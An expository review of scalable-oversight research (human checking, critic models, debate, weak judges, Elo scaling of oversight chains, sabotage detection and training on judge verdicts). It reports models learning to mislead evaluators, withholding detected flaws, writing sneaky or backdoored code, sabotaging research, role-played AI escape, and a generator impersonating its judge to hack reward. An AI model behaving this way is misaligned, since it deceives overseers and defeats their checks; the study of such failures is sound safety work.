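Most people who check AI work see an answer or a program, perhaps with comments from another model, and decide whether to accept it without a second AI arguing the other side. Researchers have measured how often people decide correctly and whether several kinds of AI assistance make them more accurate.

### Wrong answers that people accept

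Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They trained small language models with RLHF, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which.

One model chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 people who checked its work could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. Another model solved programming problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

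After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate. The right-hand column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| What the training rewarded | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and arguments like those earlier judges had believed | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
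| Answers like those chatbot users prefer | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs that pass two easy tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

In the top row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so the cause was a change in the outputs rather than less effort. The question-answering model had made up evidence before training too, but afterward its made-up evidence was more convincing and it contradicted itself less. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought of. One of its faulty programs passed every test the checker wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but people could easily find its error.

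The programming result is the least surprising, because a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because students in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It is a fair approximation of a hurried reviewer's checks, but it did not use human approval. They also trained models on correct answers, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. But the models were very small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial model that careful reviewers check.

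### Critics that point out faults

One way to help checkers is to give them a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms written by a model. In some of the summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

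People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while people who had the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time and took about as long. The criticisms people wrote with help were about as often valid. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of them valid, compared with 73% of those written without help. Still, people with help missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that Saunders and colleagues did not consider very hard.

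The same researchers found signs that a model can detect flaws it does not report. They had the model write two summaries, then chose the better one in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a criticism of each summary, and a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the criticisms, so the estimates must have contained some information missing from the criticisms. The difference between the two methods did not shrink in larger models.

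One innocent explanation is that the model may have recognised the style of a careless writer without knowing what was wrong with the summary. The gap also depended on the task, and the criticisms did better than the estimates on two of four artificial problems. But an overseer should not take a lack of criticism as proof that an output is sound. It might help to ask the critic for its estimate as well, and to check more carefully any outputs that score badly but receive no specific criticism.

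McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied code rather than summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and trained a critic called CriticGPT on people's ratings of its criticisms. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

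CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and it made more trivial complaints than people did. McAleese and colleagues found these faults hard to separate from its strengths, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug but also an imaginary one. They built a search procedure that could lengthen or shorten the list, but did not know which length would help reviewers most.

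When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, they often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their edits mainly removed invented or trivial faults, and did not make the reviews more complete. The edited reviews were still more complete than those of people working without CriticGPT, but they also contained more invented or trivial faults.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Second reviewers who had no criticism to read gave such low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it flagged a problem. CriticGPT still found serious problems in answers that had already passed a human review.

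CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code, and current models are far more capable. Newer tests of AI reviewers on scientific papers suggest that false alarms are now rarer, though not for every kind of fault. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

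*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used papers with no planted errors to count false alarms, which Litvak did not count. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general complaints. This is a problem for human overseers, because complaints about mathematics are among the hardest for a non-expert to check.

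Those tests involved AI reviewers working alone, and recent evidence on people who use them is more limited. In a controlled study for *ExCritique* (2026), people with a short time to search found more faulty examples among AI-written explanations with a tool that displayed possible problems visually than with a baseline tool. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings, the closer agreement could be chance. But if sharing a critique does make reviewers' ratings more alike, an organisation that gives everyone the same one loses much of the benefit of having several reviewers.

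A better experiment would have people judge the work before they see the AI's comments, and would measure harm as well as benefit. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of this kind with 50 students. Each will write a review that they can't change afterward. Half will then receive AI feedback, while the other half keep working alone for the same amount of time. The researchers will measure whether the feedback helps students find major problems, and whether it leads them to raise false ones or change sound judgments for the worse.

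### Judging a book by its parts

Critics are most useful when the overseer can read both the output and the material behind it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tried recursive oversight on book summarization, where people would not have time to read both.

Wu and colleagues used a program to cut novels into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text the model had been given, which at the higher levels was other summaries. The researchers estimated that without this shortcut, each piece of human feedback on a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

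The test used 40 popular books from 2020. Two people were paid to read each book, write a summary and rate other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but on average the model's were significantly worse. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than its work on any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final version.

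Someone who checked a summary against only the passage it came from could not have caught some of these mistakes. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model, which saw only the passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Splitting the book did make such errors easier to trace, because someone who doubted a claim could follow it back through the summaries to the original text.

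Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the experiment matters now only as a test of oversight. It partly succeeded, in that people who had not read the books trained a model to write sensible summaries of them. It is unclear how much judging only the parts reduced the quality of the summaries, because GPT-3 was a weak model and nobody trained a second version on judgments of whole books for comparison. More training at the higher levels did not obviously help, since a model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on all the levels.

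### Questioning the model

A checker can also question the model directly. In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions, each with four options, with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects such as law and medicine. The other came from QuALITY, the collection of story questions used in the early debate experiments. For the QuALITY questions, people could see the story but had only five minutes per question.

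| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People talking to the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. They described catching its mistakes by asking for quotations they could find in the story, asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

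These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each, but left out one from each group who did better alone than the model did. One scored 84% on the exam questions, and the other scored 89% on the stories. This made sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it also removed people whom the model might have made worse. Participants were also often too confident. On the 84 exam questions where the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, only 81% of the answers were right.

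Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people sent the model fewer messages on exam questions they got right (an average of 4.5) than on those they got wrong (5.6). A second set of data from the same team showed a larger difference. A less encouraging explanation for the result on exam questions is therefore that people may have succeeded mostly by answering what they already knew and copying the model on everything else.

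A simple calculation shows how well that can work. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. She will score 55%. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on the rest, she will score

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76%

This is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues found, even though she has not caught any errors by questioning the model. Her advantage over the model alone also shrinks as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would score 97%, only two points higher.

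The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they would have been more likely to get wrong anyway. On the story questions, answers given after longer conversations were no less accurate. People could check quotations against the text for those questions, so questioning the model may have helped more.

### Two attempts to help people resist a wrong answer

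Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, much like a single round of debate. Overall, people got 71% of the questions right, significantly fewer than the model did alone (p = 0.007). Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, but this difference was not significant.

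The arguments did help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. People who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer, so they were less likely to accept its wrong answers. That may matter more than a small change in the overall score to an overseer who mainly wants to catch errors.

Even so, people caught only a minority of the errors. Each participant received one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand, and in 72 of these 192 cases the participant still reached the right answer. In 20 of the 72, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. A model that lied consistently would be harder to catch this way.

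In the second experiment, people had much more time and could check facts. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer and the reasons for it, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet. They could not use other AI systems. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

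The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, and people who didn't scored 74% (p = 0.19). Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the lists may have wasted people's time. The lists also gave people more to think about, and Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found mental load makes automation bias worse.

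After about 16 hours of research each, the participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking. A separate group of ten people who searched the internet without seeing GPT-4's answers scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, though two others scored below 60%. This group was too small to show that seeing the AI's answer held good researchers back, but a larger study should test this.

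Most worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. The same happened with later participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may start to trust the conclusion too.

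The experiment can't fully separate this bias from the difficulty of the questions. Some searches may have turned up misleading evidence that would have fooled anyone. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to take the questions the AI got wrong and compare people who saw its answers with people who didn't, with far more than ten people in the group that didn't.

Organisations can't assume that time and internet access will make a reviewer independent. Asking people for their own opinion first is sensible, and Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. But it isn't enough by itself, because in both experiments people recorded an opinion first and still moved strongly towards the AI's.

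### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis with similar results, in which Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. They did worse on tasks that required a decision, but better on tasks that involved creating something. The overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately, so it may not apply to newer systems.

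The outcome also depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the two together usually beat either alone. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. This is probably because a person who knows the subject can tell when to take the AI's advice, while a person who knows less overrules it at the wrong times.

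This result doesn't mean people should stop checking AI work. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone, but an overseer may not know in advance which that is. Average accuracy also may not reveal that a system which is usually right occasionally makes a disastrous mistake. And a fall in accuracy means something different when the overseer can reject an answer without having to supply another.

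Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. An overseer rejects 60 of the wrong answers, but also 90 of the right ones. If she switches every rejected answer to its opposite, 870 will be right, down from 900. If she can instead send the rejected answers to an expert, she is left with 850 accepted answers, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate is then 4.7% among the accepted answers, compared with 10% among the original 1,000, and the expert has to check only 150.

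## Experiments in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one

Because experiments with people are slow, many researchers replace the human judge with an AI model weaker than the one it oversees. Each verdict costs little, and the same model can judge a question under every experimental condition without remembering its earlier attempts. The questions have known answers, so a program can score the verdicts. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is than the system it oversees, which is hard to do with people.

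A weaker AI standing in for a person may not judge as a person would, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has already shown. It may also be too similar to the model it judges. Kenton and colleagues caution that the two models in their 2026 experiment had similar designs and training data, whereas a person facing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. Developers have mostly trained models to answer questions, so models may have had less training in weighing two sides of an argument.

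### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the main methods on nine sets of 128 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and four models judged them, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Some questions were about a passage that the judge could not see. The rest covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and for these the judge had the same information as the debaters. The models are now old, but no later experiment has compared the methods on so many kinds of question.

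Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of question, but its results against direct answering were mixed. When the passage was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better when they could read the passage. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro do worse than they did alone. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, for which the benefit was small or absent, are the fairest test, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

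Debate looked better when the arguing model chose its own answer. In open consultancy, the consultant chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question, and the judge found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

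Overall accuracy may not reflect the value of that trade. Suppose 84% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Adding an opponent lowers these acceptance rates to 90% and 50%. The judge's accuracy only rises from 83% to 84%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 14% to 10%. That reduction matters most if the verdicts will be used as training rewards.

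Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds of debate helped the judge no more than one round did. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, but the effect was weaker than Khan and colleagues had reported for questions about stories.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a gentler form of debate with newer models, on tasks where the judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution:

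1. A proposer writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees, with reasons.
3. The two exchange further speeches.
4. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They tested three pairs of models on 976 programming problems and two pairs on the 120 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post they updated in June 2026.

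They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the equally weighted average of how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5 out of 100.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and its defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
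|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
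| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to about 7 points with a simpler judge prompt, because the judge then did better under consultancy. For all three pairs that improved, debate helped mainly by lowering the share of wrong solutions the judge approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as under consultancy.

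Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped on five of the eight rows in the table, including gpt-oss on mathematics, where it beat consultancy by 6 points. But that judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled it, and the critic only corrected for that. Full debate beat showing the judge the solution alone by more than two points on only four of the eight rows.

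A reader of the post worried that macro-F1 might unfairly favour debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that say "right" and "wrong" in balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. Debate also raised plain accuracy, by about 11 percentage points for each of the two logic pairs and by 8 for the larger Qwen pair on code, so the gains are real but smaller than those measured by macro-F1.

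The same reader fairly objected that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The experiment shows that an honest second opinion can help a weak judge, but it doesn't show what would happen if the critic tried to mislead the judge.

#### Why it worked for some pairs

All the stronger models were better at checking solutions than producing them, so this ability can't explain why debate helped some judges and not others. In the original five pairs, debate helped when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little to the judge's own assessment.

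The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself. The successful judges did so in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge dropped from 61–67% to 25–53%. When given a critique, these two judges tended to summarise it instead of testing it.

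Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic too much. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, and Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pair, one measure of the judge's success at recognising the right verdict was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, which would lower the judge's score anyway. But if the judge adds little to the critic's verdict, an overseer could use that verdict directly and would then have to trust the critic, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

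A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. For the three successful pairs on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second consultant, so that consultancy used a similar amount of computing, but this did not close the gap. For labelling finished solutions, it seems sensible to use one independent critique and skip the later speeches.

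Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic beats the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic, before anyone relies on the method. This rule is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five judge-critic pairs. The test also needs problems with known answers, which an overseer reviewing research plans may not have. In every pair, the judge and the critic came from the same family of models, so they may have had the same blind spots.

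### Picking the arguments that win

The solutions these judges labelled had not been chosen to win their approval. Training would push an AI towards solutions that the judge approves of, but it is expensive. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated this effect by generating many solutions and keeping the ones the judge rated highest, a method called *best-of-n*.

For each question, the stronger model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of 10 solutions, or if the critic also chose its most damaging critique. The full set of arguments cost about $500 per question.

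Selection of this kind can magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose 2 of the 50 solutions are wrong but impress the judge more than any others. A random choice picks one of these two 4% of the time. If the proposer draws 20 times from the pool and keeps the judge's favourite, it submits one of them 56% of the time.

Similarly, on the programming problems, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and the judge saw no critique, stronger selection made the judge more confident in the chosen solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. So rebuttals may help more when a system searches for solutions the judge will rate highly than when the judge labels solutions chosen in advance.

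Choosing the most damaging critique did not work measurably better than using an ordinary one. This bears on the theory of debate, which relies on both sides playing as well as they can. But the main experiment had only 28 questions, and choosing among a limited number of critiques produces noisy results, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The models also wrote without any private reasoning, and critics sometimes listed several imaginary flaws before they found a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

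Arcadia Alignment also tested whether the extra text alone explained the gains by giving the proposer more thinking time instead of a debate. Debate still did better on programming and logic, but worse on formal proofs. Best-of-n selects among answers to one question at a time, so it can't test whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge on every question.

### How far a chain of overseers can reach

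In recursive oversight, a weak model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

They turned oversight into games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rated both with the *Elo* system that chess players use. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because it may be better at one role than the other. The ratings predict the result of a game:

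chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here *d* is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer's rating is 400 points lower, it wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared models' skill at each game with their general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models. They expected skill to stay flat until a model was able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model had mastered the game. Results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern. For games that resemble oversight more closely, they estimated the slope of the rising section for each role.

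The slopes indicate whether oversight gets easier or harder as both sides improve. It gets easier if overseers gain more skill from each point of general ability than their opponents do. The table gives estimated success rates for the four games when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With a gap that large, people on Chatbot Arena should prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times in eleven.

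| Game | What the overseer has to do | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden behaviour | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

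Elasky and colleagues cite debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, but its rate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. More encouragingly, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more able judges did better, while more able debaters were no better at defeating them. On another set of questions, neither side improved much with ability.

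The result for hidden behaviour in programs also needs careful interpretation. Stronger models won more often as opponents, mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work. Among the altered programs that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. The programs were also short, and people could often see what was wrong with them.

#### Choosing the number of steps

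The success rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game. Adding steps makes the gap at each step smaller, but it also adds chances to fail, because every step must succeed.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each of those points adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that an overseer facing a system of equal general ability would be 800 points ahead. The formula then gives these results:

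| Steps | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | 98% | 85% |
| 20 | 99% | 78% |

Five steps are best here. If the game doesn't give the overseer such an advantage, adding steps lowers the chance of success. With a gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best whenever the two roles are evenly matched at equal ability and gain skill at the same rate.

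A chain of oversight may also have to work more than once. Engels and colleagues consider a scenario in which people need a new round of oversight at regular intervals and can't recover from a failure. If each round had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that people had lost control would be more than 50% by the seventh round.

These percentages don't predict whether people will keep control of advanced AI. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the chains from them, treating the steps as independent, although an error at one step could make later errors more likely. They also told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to. Their largest assumption is that winning a game produces a trustworthy overseer for the next step, but noticing that one program contains hidden behaviour doesn't make the model that wrote it honest. The method is the useful part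 of the work, and developers could apply it to tests that more closely resemble their own oversight.

### Finding sabotage in safety research

Most of these tasks have short answers that a program can mark. AI safety research is harder to judge, and judging it matters more if people are going to leave much of it to AI systems. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate could help a judge recognise research that someone had deliberately sabotaged.

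The experiments used a benchmark built from nine existing pieces of AI safety research. A reviewer sees a project's code, either the honest version or one with a subtle planted fault, and has to tell which it is. In earlier tests on the benchmark, people did this poorly. Such faults matter because many spoiled studies could gradually distort what a field believes, even if one alone might do little harm.

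Debate gave little or no benefit over a judge working alone. The researchers had more success when they ran many agents in parallel, each looking for one narrowly defined kind of fault. This raised the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) by about 0.09, but the gain was within the range of chance, and the work is still in progress. AUROC is the probability that a reviewer finds a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. With a gain of 0.09, the reviewer would order about nine more of every 100 such pairs correctly.

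Both results would make sense if the hard part is finding the fault in a large project. A debater that hasn't found it has nothing useful to tell the judge, whereas an agent with one narrow question can search the whole project for the answer. That would also fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it can spot errors better than the judge can. However, narrow searches cover only the faults that someone thought to look for, so a capable saboteur who could guess which faults those were would choose a different kind.

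## Experiments that train models on a judge's verdicts

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training is a much harsher test of a judge than a single debate, because the model receives thousands of verdicts, and each one makes it a little more likely to repeat whatever won the judge's approval.

Suppose a judge approves any solution that ends with "I have double-checked this", and a model ends one answer in 1,000 that way. In a single test, the weakness hardly affects the results. But in training, those answers earn more reward. If each round of training multiplies the odds of such an ending by 1.5, about half of the model's answers will end this way after 17 rounds, and more than 99% after 30.

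A trick like this can also carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, models trained on a judge's verdicts earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on the ones they had practised. A model trained on the right answers did noticeably worse on new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

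### Earlier training experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to debate questions about stories that a judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments, and its confidence in a debater's answer was the reward. After the debater's training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often (p < 10⁻⁶), although the judge had not changed. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

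The debater learned to quote the story almost twice as much, while the consultant became more repetitive. The debater's new skills also carried over to a second judge, GPT-4o, far more reliably than the consultant's did, so the consultant had probably learned the first judge's quirks. Rebuttals seemed to contribute little, since judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when they read two consultants' arguments side by side, each written without seeing the other. Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers that the models defended, the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

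In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed the judge's weaknesses by retraining it. They trained one model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles, helpful and sneaky. In both roles, the model earned reward for solutions that a much smaller judge model, the verifier, scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. Before each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

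The sneaky model kept finding wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, but this took longer in later rounds. People with 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful model's work, even though no person took part in the training. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it became more accurate still, but its solutions were largely unintelligible. Making solutions easy to check therefore meant giving up some accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Their method also needs the right answers to train each new verifier, so developers can't apply it directly to work that nobody can mark.

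### Debate before a judge that never changes

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the judge frozen and gave it no right answers. Each debate went like this:

1. The generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
2. The critic reads it and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*.

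One model, of about the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both generator and critic and learned from both roles. It could reason privately before writing to the judge. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong American school students, and the researchers used the right answers only to measure the results. They explain in their post that developers would keep only the generator's first answer after training, because the critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

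To measure reward hacking, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance:

MCC = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here *a* is the number of right answers the judge approves, *b* the wrong answers it approves, *c* the right answers it rejects and *d* the wrong answers it rejects.

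Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are right. At first the judge approves 63 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.77. After the model learns to persuade the judge, the judge approves 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.92, but the MCC drops to 0.29 and the model is no better at mathematics.

Training without a critic followed this pattern, except that accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and the rate of this behaviour had reached about 90% by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

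With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks on new problems were:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The estimate that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap is imprecise, partly because the upper reference comes from a single training run. If the true value of the upper reference were 75.85%, the low end of the range Kenton and colleagues give, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap.

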